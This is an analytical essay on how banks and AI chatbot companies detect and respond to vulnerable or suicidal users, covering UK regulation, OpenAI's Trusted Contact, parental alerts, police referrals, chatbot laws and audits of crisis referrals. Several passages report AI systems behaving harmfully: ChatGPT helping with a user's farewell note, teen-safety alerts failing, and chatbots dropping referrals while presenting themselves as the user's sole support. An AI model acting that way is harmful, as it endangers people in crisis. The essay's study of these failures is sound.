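A bank that looks for signs of vulnerability has to process sensitive information about its customers. In March 2026 the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, published a joint statement on how to do this. They say that data protection law doesn't prevent firms from supporting vulnerable customers, but that firms have to meet its conditions (FCA and ICO, 2026).

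According to the statement, signs of vulnerability can appear in conversations, in how a customer uses a product and in transactions. In one example, a firm analysed chat messages and transactions to score customers for potential vulnerability, then used the scores to adjust the support it gave particular customers. The example shows that the regulators don't object to such scores in principle, but it isn't evidence that this one works, because they give no figures on how often it was right.

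Any use of personal data needs a lawful basis, such as consent, a contract or the firm's legitimate interests. Health data needs a second justification, which can be the customer's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A firm relying on public interest must meet one of 23 conditions in British law. The most relevant conditions cover safeguarding people at risk and protecting the economic well-being of certain people.

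The FCA explains the economic condition in an appendix to FG21/1. A firm can record health data without consent if it needs to do so to protect an adult at economic risk and either can't reasonably be expected to get consent or would undermine the protection by asking. That might apply to a customer who seems too unwell to discuss a sudden run of spending. The firm would have to show why it needed the data and have a written policy on using it. A note such as "doesn't open letters because of anxiety" counts as health data, and so might a note that only describes an adjustment for the customer, if someone could infer the illness from it.

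Under the joint statement, firms also have to tell customers how they use the information, collect no more than they need, keep it accurate and delete it when they no longer need it. A bank that scored all its customers using health data would have to assess the privacy risks first, because it would be processing such data on a large scale.

Customers have a right to human intervention when a system makes a decision without any human involvement and that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In these cases, the firm must tell the customer about the decision, give them a simple way to ask for a human or challenge the result, and regularly check that the system works as intended. The rules are stricter if the decision uses health data.

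An automatic loan refusal would probably qualify, but a chatbot's failure to understand a request to pay a bill probably wouldn't, even if the customer then missed the payment. So this right is much narrower than the easier access to a person that customers wanted in the Payments Association's survey. Most of that access falls under the Consumer Duty's broader requirement for firms to provide support that meets customers' needs.

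### Waiting to be told, or working it out

A bank that relies on customers to disclose their vulnerability usually gets accurate information, and the customer knows what the bank knows. But only a minority disclose, and many people don't apply the word "vulnerable" to themselves. Computer Weekly's *Can AI identify financially vulnerable people better than humans?* describes a survey in which 19% of British adults called themselves vulnerable, while about two-thirds met the FCA's criteria.

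Nice, a company that sells customer service software, commissioned that survey and argues that people find it easier to confide in a chatbot. The survey found that 34% of consumers were uncomfortable discussing mental health with human agents, and 21% were uncomfortable discussing money. This is evidence that some people are embarrassed to discuss these subjects with a person, but not that they are more comfortable with a chatbot. If Nice is right, though, a chatbot should warn customers before a human joins.

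A bank can get customers to disclose more by asking what they need instead of whether they are vulnerable. A customer can answer "Would you like more time, or someone to go through this with you?" without revealing a diagnosis. One firm in the FCA's review invited customers to discuss their wellbeing in its app and made clear that no problem was too small.

Inferring vulnerability can reach customers who don't disclose it, but it produces more mistakes than relying on disclosure. Suppose 2% of a bank's customers have recently lost a partner. If the bank's software were as accurate as the detector in the earlier hypothetical example, almost three in four of the customers it flagged would not have lost a partner. If the bank sent condolences to everyone flagged, it would baffle or alarm most of them. The mistakes would do little harm if the bank only showed those customers a link to its support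 services.

Customers can feel spied on even when a firm's inference about them is correct. They know that a bank processes their payments, but few expect it to deduce from those payments that their marriage is ending. Customers can also feel insulted by an inference. Of the vulnerable customers in the Payments Association's survey who couldn't finish a task, 20% thought the tool had made a negative assumption about them.

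The most serious risk is that a bank uses a flag against the customer. A record of gambling or mental illness could make a lender less willing to lend, and a customer who suspects this has good reason not to disclose it. One respondent to the same survey said that AI had blocked an application because of a registered power of attorney. This is one unverified account, but it shows how a sensible arrangement for managing money could become an obstacle.

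It can be hard to tell whether a firm is protecting a customer or excluding them. CMS describes a firm with high-risk products that looked for customers whose deposits were high for their declared income, a possible sign that they were borrowing to trade. The firm checked on their welfare and closed some accounts. This may have saved people from ruin, but it would have needlessly excluded a customer who had inherited the money, so someone should ask where the money came from before closing an account.

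Refusing to collect any data wouldn't prevent unfair treatment either, and could leave it unnoticed. In another example from the FCA and ICO, a lender compared its credit refusals with the support needs that applicants had reported. It found that an automated policy was turning down applicants with mobility needs whose main income was benefits, and it reviewed the policy.

The FCA has moved somewhat towards encouraging firms to infer vulnerability. In 2021 it told firms that staff should encourage disclosure when they saw clear signs of vulnerability but didn't have to look for it beyond that. In its 2025 review of banks, the FCA encouraged firms to consider other ways to identify customers who need more support, and listed using transaction patterns and AI as good practice.

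The safest approach is to use inference to decide whether to ask about vulnerability, and to base the record on the customer's answer. FG21/1 supports a similar approach for staff. If a customer briefly mentions something that may indicate vulnerability, staff should sensitively ask whether it affects what the customer needs, or offer a service that might help. If the customer clearly doesn't want to talk about it, further questions may be unreasonable. This approach still misses people who hide a problem and decline every offer, but a secret label on their account would rarely help them much.

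### Ireland, Australia and the United States

Ireland's approach is closest to Britain's. The Central Bank of Ireland's revised Consumer Protection Code, which took effect in March 2026, uses a very similar definition and refers to "consumers in vulnerable circumstances". It also lets customers name a trusted contact whom the firm can approach if it is worried about them. This resembles the option in ChatGPT, but a bank is more likely to be worried about fraud or financial abuse than suicide.

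Under Australian credit law, if a borrower tells a lender, orally or in writing, that they can't meet their repayments, the lender has to consider changing the terms. The borrower doesn't have to use any special words. A chatbot that answers "I can't pay this month" with a list of payment methods could cause the lender to miss a request it is legally required to consider. Most Australian banks also promise, in an industry code, to take extra care with vulnerable customers.

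The United States has no equivalent of the Consumer Duty. In a 2023 report on chatbots, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that banks could break existing law if a chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge, or trapped people in loops without access to a human. The report created no new right to reach a human, but the following year the Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let customers do so by pressing a single button. The report's reasoning resembles the Australian rule because it depends on what the customer is trying to do, so nobody has to decide whether the customer is vulnerable.

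### A bereaved customer moves her savings

Suppose a woman tells her British bank's chatbot that her husband died three weeks ago and that she wants to move £60,000 from their joint savings to a new account. She has disclosed her bereavement, so the bank doesn't have to infer it. The chatbot could probably complete the transfer in two minutes, and that may be what she wants.

Bereavement alone wouldn't justify a live transfer. If she had asked for a branch's opening hours, the chatbot should have given them and mentioned the bereavement team. But she is making a large and possibly irreversible decision at a time when many people find it hard to concentrate, so a person should be involved before the money moves.

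The chatbot can follow TEXAS, a routine the FCA recommends for staff: thank the customer, explain how the bank will use the information, get explicit consent (or check for objections, if the bank relies on another legal basis), ask about her needs, and signpost her to help. For example, it could thank her for telling the bank, offer to pass her message to the bereavement team so she doesn't have to repeat it, and ask whether she would rather type or talk.

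The adviser should then ask whose name the new account is in, what kind of account it is, and why she decided to move the money now. If it is an instant-access account in her own name, the adviser should help her move the money promptly. Delay can also cause harm. The FCA found that some bereaved customers and people acting under a power of attorney went long periods without access to money for essential bills while banks guarded against fraud and abuse.

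She may instead want an account that pays a better rate but locks the money away for five years. The FCA suggests firms give customers more time for decisions like this after a distressing life event. The adviser could point out that she may need cash for the funeral or for bills her husband used to pay, and suggest waiting a few weeks. But grief doesn't make her incapable of deciding, so the choice is hers if she understands the terms and still wants the account.

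If a customer says that a man phoned yesterday, told her that her savings were in danger and gave her a new account number, she is probably the target of a fraud. The adviser should hold the payment to that account and explain why. FG21/1 says that it may be appropriate to contact a relative when a firm suspects fraud or coercion, subject to data protection law. But the adviser should normally ask the customer first, because a relative could be responsible.

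All three versions could begin with the same message, so the chatbot can't choose the right response by scoring her vulnerability. It could ask the adviser's first questions itself and pass on the answers. If she wrote that she saw no point in living without her husband, the acute crisis would take priority. FG21/1 recognises that a firm may need to inform the authorities when someone's life is at serious risk.

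Afterwards, the adviser could record that she was recently bereaved, prefers chat and would like the bank to check in three months whether she still needs extra help. FG21/1 praises an energy company that agrees similar review dates with its customers. The record shouldn't call her vulnerable or speculate that she is depressed. The bank should also check whether bereaved customers who start with the chatbot get access to their money as quickly as other customers, and whether they lose more to fraud or early withdrawal charges.

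## What do AI companies do now, and what does the law require?

Most AI companies respond to an acute crisis with a referral and leave the next step to the user. OpenAI can also notify a teenager's parent or an adult the user has chosen, and it can notify the police if a user threatens someone else. California and New York require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but neither state requires a human to read or join the conversation.

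### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. The announcement and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address and, ideally, a phone number. This works for personal accounts in most countries, but not for accounts in a company's or university's shared workspace.
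2. The adult has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems look for talk of suicide or self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they flag a conversation, the user sees a message that OpenAI may notify the contact, with suggestions for starting a conversation with that person.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
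6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without a transcript or any details of the chat.

According to the help page, no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose unless the user has seen the warning in step 4. This is more honest than a secret review, and it gives the user a chance to call the contact first. But users can remove a contact at any time, so someone who regrets what they wrote could presumably do so while the reviewers are still reading.

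Suppose the widower had already named his daughter as his Trusted Contact, and the system flags his message at 11:20 p.m. If the review takes the full hour, she gets the alert at 12:20 a.m., when she may be asleep. An hour is quick for a company reviewing messages from around the world, but 988 answers most calls in well under a minute. Trusted Contact therefore suits someone who would benefit from a visit the next day better than someone who might act that night. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

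The daughter then has to decide what to do. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to ask her father directly whether he is thinking of ending his life and might do something soon. It tells her to call the emergency services if he can't stay safe, and to try another trusted person if she can't reach him. This is good advice, but it leaves the decision about active rescue to a relative with no training who hasn't seen the conversation. She can't tell whether her father expressed a vague wish to be dead or described a plan. The reviewers could give her some idea of the urgency without quoting him, although they might falsely reassure her if they misjudged it.

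Few people may know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. In September 2026 NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When she asked about the feature in voice mode, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it in text chats to people who seem suicidal and very distressed.

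That is a bad time to introduce it, because the contact still has to accept an invitation. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher quoted earlier, would ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who tried the feature for NPR, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. In her organisation's focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But these participants were already in peer support groups, so they may be more willing than most to involve another person.

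OpenAI has published no figures on the feature, so outsiders can't tell how many notices it has sent, how many were false positives, or whether the contacts reached the user in time.

### Alerts to parents

Parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's since September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents can't read the teenager's conversations, and either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If automated systems and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

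OpenAI has since added alerts for when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity, according to a 13 July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish edition of its post on the controls. Fiction, gaming and general anger are not supposed to trigger these alerts. In August, the company announced additional notifications about eating disorders as part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17.

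The best outside test suggests that the alerts to parents often fail. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (7 October 2026), testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026). Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

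The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. There is a reasonable case for using history, since it could prevent alarms over a single dark joke and can reveal a slow decline that one chat would not. OpenAI also reports that, in its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, carrying short safety summaries from one conversation to the next improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. But a teenager can be in danger the first time she mentions suicide. If the institute is right, families who link accounts because they are already worried get the weakest protection in the first few weeks.

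Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The headline figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a conversation can contain dozens of prompts and needs only one alert. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is harder to dismiss. However, the testers were adults playing a part, and a test of missed alerts can't show how many needless ones a more sensitive system would send. The institute is part of the American charity Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

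After the August launch, ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought its test conversations warranted. Some teenagers may never get the protections. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, but test accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version even after the testers said they were 13.

When OpenAI published *Introducing parental controls*, it was still working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

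### Threats to other people

OpenAI changed its approach to police referrals after a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured about 25. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that the company had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees had reviewed the posts. The automated system and the handoff to human reviewers had both worked, but the reviewers decided that the case fell below the threshold for a referral.

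O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company made this decision because it had not found credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, the means and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the suspect had opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the suspect. Banning a dangerous user therefore doesn't end the danger, and may only hide it from the company.

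In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats to others to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, is firmer and states that the company does notify police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Trained staff first assess each flag in context, and serious cases are investigated further using structured criteria and advice from mental health experts. The post describes police notification only for threats to others. For self-harm, it mentions crisis resources, trusted people and, in the most serious cases, directing the user to seek emergency help.

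Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. That is about 15 a week from a product with over a billion weekly users. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is too many or too few, because OpenAI didn't give the number of flags, the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter.

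One case that OpenAI linked to as evidence of the referrals' value also shows how much they can harm the user. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators need both sides of a conversation to judge what a user meant. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man spent almost two months in custody because of a false positive.

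OpenAI announced another response on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Ending a chat doesn't bring in a human, so it isn't a handoff. It could stop ChatGPT from helping with a plan, but it also ends any chance of calming the user down, so a reviewer should at least read the conversation that led to it.

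### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

The other large companies have mostly described referrals. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. When it finds them, a banner offers helplines and other human support in the user's country. The banner can appear without an employee reading the conversation, and the user decides whether to contact anyone.

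Anthropic sometimes contacts the police about users' conversations. Brinsa (2026), a commentator on chatbot failures, writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company voluntarily reported two Claude conversations within six weeks, including one in which a user allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa adds that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports. Two cases are little evidence of the company's general practice, but Claude users evidently can't assume that nobody will read or report what they write.

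Google's Gemini also gives helpline details to users who talk about suicide. In 2025, Google's privacy notice said that human reviewers read some Gemini chats to improve Google's products. These reviews are for quality control rather than crisis review, and a reviewer might see a desperate message long after the user sent it.

In 2025 Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and to direct them to expert help instead. The company goes much further on Facebook, where since 2017 its staff have reviewed posts that software flags for suicide risk and alerted the emergency services in serious cases. Users may find this less intrusive than they would in a private chat, because posts are usually meant for other people to read. Still, it shows that a company with a vast number of users can arrange active rescue for suicide risk.

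In 2024, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that points users to a crisis line when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. It will miss many users who avoid those phrases. In 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It also offered parents a weekly summary of a teenager's time spent and favourite characters, but the summary left out what anyone had written, so it wouldn't have alerted a parent to a crisis. In the simulated conversations described earlier, the company's characters fully recognised an explicit suicide plan less than a third of the time.

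Most of these descriptions are about a year old or older, and the companies may have changed their practices since. On this evidence, OpenAI has the most developed system for telling a third party about a suicidal user. It has also published the most about its system, which makes its failures easier to find.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition could plausibly include general chatbots as well as companion apps. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, such as a bank's support chatbot.

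An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before it lets a companion chatbot talk to users. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notifications it issued. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

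New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Unlike California's law, it doesn't give users a right to sue.

| Law | Referral to a crisis service | Human in the conversation | Published protocol |
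|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Required | Not required | Required, with yearly reports from July 2027 |
| New York, AI companion law | Required | Not required | Protocol required, but not its publication |
| European Union, AI Act | No specific duty | Not required for a user in crisis | No specific duty |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act as passed in 2023 | No specific duty for chatbots | Not required | No specific duty for chatbots |

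The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human. A chatbot that deliberately kept a lonely user from seeking help might violate the ban, but one that simply failed to offer a helpline probably wouldn't.

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly requires platforms and search engines to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. A service covered by the Act could breach those duties by encouraging suicide, but the Act as passed didn't clearly cover a chatbot that only talks to its own user. Separately, the financial regulator imposes broader duties on British banks to make human support available.

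Illinois comes closest to requiring a human. An August 2025 law there restricts therapy to licensed professionals and bars AI from conducting therapeutic conversations with clients. The law prevents companies from selling a chatbot as a therapist, but it doesn't specify how a general chatbot must respond to a user in crisis. Legislators in several other American states considered chatbot bills in 2026.

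The law on threats to others is mostly permissive. American federal law allows, but doesn't require, communications providers to disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. But a therapist in California can have a duty to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Van Dort calls for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. A duty to report would reduce companies' discretion, but if they were penalized for failing to report and not for reporting needlessly, they would have good reason to send the police far too many reports.

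The referral duties in California and New York don't require a company to help users reach a person. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, who died before either law took effect, and that would have satisfied the referral requirement. California's separate duty to prevent harmful content might have mattered more, because ChatGPT eventually helped with her farewell note.

These laws still set a useful minimum. Before them, a small companion app could ignore a suicidal message without breaking any rule written for chatbots. Any developer can also afford to provide a referral, whereas requiring companies to supply counsellors might drive small ones out of the market or lead them to ban all talk of suicide.

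### Privacy, scale and emergencies

OpenAI said it doesn't report self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. Privacy is a strong argument against active rescue, especially given how badly a police visit can go. It also helps explain why OpenAI notifies an adult's contact about suicide only if the user has signed up, but will report a threat to someone else without the user's consent, since the potential victim hasn't agreed to accept any risk for the sake of the user's privacy.

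Privacy is a weak argument against offering a live transfer, however, because users who want privacy can decline. Scale is a stronger objection. OpenAI's 2025 percentages imply that, among 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten accepted a half-hour conversation with a counsellor, that would take 90,000 hours a week. With each counsellor spending 25 hours a week talking to users, OpenAI would need 3,600 of them, working in dozens of languages and through the night. Its existing review team is tiny and can't keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center. Hiring and supervising that many counsellors would be very difficult, though not obviously impossible for a company with one of the world's largest consumer products. OpenAI could also start with one country and only the most urgent cases.

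The companies' third reason is that a chatbot is not an emergency service. Users need to know this so they don't rely on a chatbot for rescue. But people in danger still use chatbots, and Wilcox told NPR that they need a human trained to assess suicide risk. Trusted Contact brings in a human who usually doesn't have that training.

Better data would help settle some of these disagreements. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, covering violence prevention and other safety issues. Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to publishing specific figures, such as referrals by country or the number of chats it ended. It is also unclear how much the report will include about suicide.

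California's yearly reports will have a different weakness because they will count referrals. A company that shows a helpline to ten million people who don't need it will look more active than one that shows it to a million who do. The count won't include people the detector missed or show whether anyone called. A company could learn more by asking a sample of users a few days later whether they had talked to anyone, and it could publish the answers.

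## What should happen when the user declines or no human is free?

When a user declines human help, the system should keep talking, ask why, and later make a second offer that takes the answer into account. It should also keep talking while the user waits for a human, because the user has no other help until someone arrives. Most chatbots already keep talking after a user declines, but they rarely ask why.

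### Why people choose an AI in a crisis

People's reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain why they refuse a referral. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 American adults in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity. In a written survey of about 45 minutes, respondents described one memorable episode: what set it off, why they chose AI, what they asked for and what they did next.

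A third (33%) feared that a human would judge them, 32% had no professional or peer available at the time, and 26% didn't want to be a burden. Some had a regular therapist but nobody to talk to during a crisis. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. These reasons call for different offers of help. Someone who fears judgement may prefer an anonymous text line to a relative. If the problem is that a therapist isn't available at night, the person needs a service that is open then.

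After the conversation, 60% took a step that the researchers considered helpful: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Nobody called a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly suggested it. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot mostly repeated this advice, went to sleep.

The sample probably makes chatbots look more helpful than they are, since 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many respondents would have taken the same steps anyway. Only four respondents turned to AI while actively suicidal, so the survey is weak evidence about the most dangerous conversations.

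### What chatbots do after a refusal

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested refusals directly. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots, in three stages:

1. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts in words adapted from the Columbia scale. A third of the openings expressed a wish to be dead, a third active thoughts of suicide, and a third an intent to act.
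2. When the chatbot recommended a person or service, the user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. The user declined again each time the chatbot repeated a recommendation, up to ten times.
3. The user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the chatbot's first reply. But the chatbots differed widely in persistence, which the researchers measured as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, 0.01. Eight chatbots dropped the referral at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

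| Chatbot | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1% | 99.2% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
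| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety and almost never mentioned outside help, but it usually returned to the referral once the user changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly ever returned to it. The second stage ended at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that postponed its second offer by one message to listen got the same low persistence score as one that never made a second offer.

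Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was keeping the user from getting it. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The association is strong, but several of the 17 chatbots are closely related models, including four Claude models that all scored near zero on persistence.

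Persistence depended more on which chatbot the user was talking to than on how much danger the user was in. On average, the chatbots kept recommending help through 4.3 refusals when the user had stated suicidal intent and 3.0 when the user had expressed a wish to be dead. They distinguished the two better after the change of subject, when they returned to the referral in 68% of conversations involving intent and 40% of those involving a wish to be dead.

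Nepal and colleagues also compared two versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version always persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two product lines, but only slightly in the others. The data can't show why. One guess is that developers were responding to complaints about chatbots that push crisis lines on everyone.

Nobody knows how much persistence is right, so it isn't clear that less is worse. Repeating the same phone number ten times could drive a user away. Dropping the subject after one "no thanks" is also hard to defend, since reluctance is common among suicidal people and may not last. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, lists handoffs for users who prefer talking to AI among the problems developers still have to solve.

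The audit has other limits. The simulated user had no age or history and gave the same refusals whatever the chatbot asked, so even a good question never got a real answer. The researchers reached the models through a developer interface, without the extra instructions and safety features of consumer apps, so they would not have seen Claude.ai's helpline banner, for example. A language model coded the replies' content, and the team checked its coding against one person's reading of 100 replies.

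### Does a standard referral serve the user or the company?

A standard helpline message can protect a company from lawsuits even if it does nothing for the user. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that this is why some chatbots answer a person in crisis with a refusal or a template. A teenager who is telling someone about a crisis for the first time may take the template as a brush-off and not try again. The template is also of little use to someone who has had a bad experience with a crisis line.

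Their alternative is for chatbots to act like community helpers, the teachers, religious leaders and peers whom suicide prevention programmes train to notice distress and connect people to care. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about risk and stay supportive before and during a referral. It would also work out a next step the user could manage, such as a local support group, an online counsellor or housing advice. It would tell the user plainly that trained humans are more reliable than it is.

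Seven of the 14 authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, while preparing the paper. Two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The paper suggests shielding developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines, which could benefit Microsoft. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but the paper reports no test of its proposal. It also relies partly on the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, all ten of whom contributed to this paper.

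It is also less accurate to call current chatbots cold and avoidant than it might have been for older ones. In the September audit, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in more than 80% of their replies after a refusal. But nearly all of them still don't help users work out what is stopping them from getting help.

A supportive chatbot could also become a substitute for human help. Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes this happened to her daughter. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 American social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. Each read two or three invented messages from young people, with two real chatbot replies to each, and judged whether the replies would leave the child better or worse off.

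Most wanted chatbots to connect children with human support rather than replace it. They also considered a flat refusal harmful, because a child who already feels alone may conclude that nobody will ever help. Some accepted that a chatbot was better than nothing for a child with no one else. One thought that none of these conversations should happen in ChatGPT, and wanted a system already connected to trained people.

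The wording of a referral can put a child off too. One practitioner warned that a girl who doesn't realise her relationship with an adult is abusive won't call a line with "sexual assault" in its name. The same practitioner thought describing school staff as mandated reporters, who must by law report suspected abuse, would terrify most children. But a chatbot shouldn't hide this duty from a child who asks whether a teacher will keep a secret, because a child who feels tricked may not confide in anyone again.

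Kaveladze and colleagues also warn against emotional reliance, so the two groups mostly agree. They are more likely to disagree about a user who comes back every night and always refuses other help. Kaveladze and colleagues would let the conversations continue if the user sees the chatbot as the best help available. One of the practitioners thought that a chatbot has to stop supporting a child at some point, or the child won't seek real therapy. Neither study followed users over time, so neither can show which approach is better. In an acute crisis, though, ending the conversation removes the only support the user has accepted, which seems clearly worse than risking some reliance.

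### How many people follow a referral?

A little under half of people follow a referral from a human counsellor. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 654 callers whom an American crisis line had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through. The share was 76.7% among callers already in treatment and 26.1% among the rest, so a referral works less well for people who have no care yet. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* reports a similar figure for krisenchat, a German text service for young people. Of 247 users, 48.6% contacted the person or service their counsellor had recommended.

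Automated referrals have had less consistent results. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a tool meant to encourage people at risk of suicide to use crisis services. Nobody reported using one in the follow-up survey, although three people reported doing so in separate daily surveys. The most common reasons for not using one were that people didn't think it would help (46% of responses) and that they had handled the problem alone (42%). The gap between human and automated referrals may partly reflect who received them, since the callers and krisenchat users had already chosen to contact a human.

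Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, tested the question that chatbots almost never ask. Their trial took place on Koko, an app where users support one another. Software and moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. It also asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use one. Only 21.8% said "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of common reasons for not using a service and read a short reply to each:

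- 53% just wanted to chat.
- 43% didn't want anyone to call the police.
- 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense.
- 20% didn't trust professionals.
- 14% didn't have a phone.

About 41% of participants answered a follow-up survey, typically around 11 hours later. Of these, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the other group. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used one, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one extra person for every 23 who got the questions. The results are self-reported, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. Of the respondents who had not said "very likely", 43% went on to use a service, so users who decline at first often use one later.

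A Dutch trial had less encouraging results. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, studied visitors to the helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little wish to contact it. Half received a message tailored to their main reason for not making contact, most often a belief that their problems weren't serious enough, and half received general advice. Everyone who reached the end saw two buttons, one to leave and one to contact the helpline.

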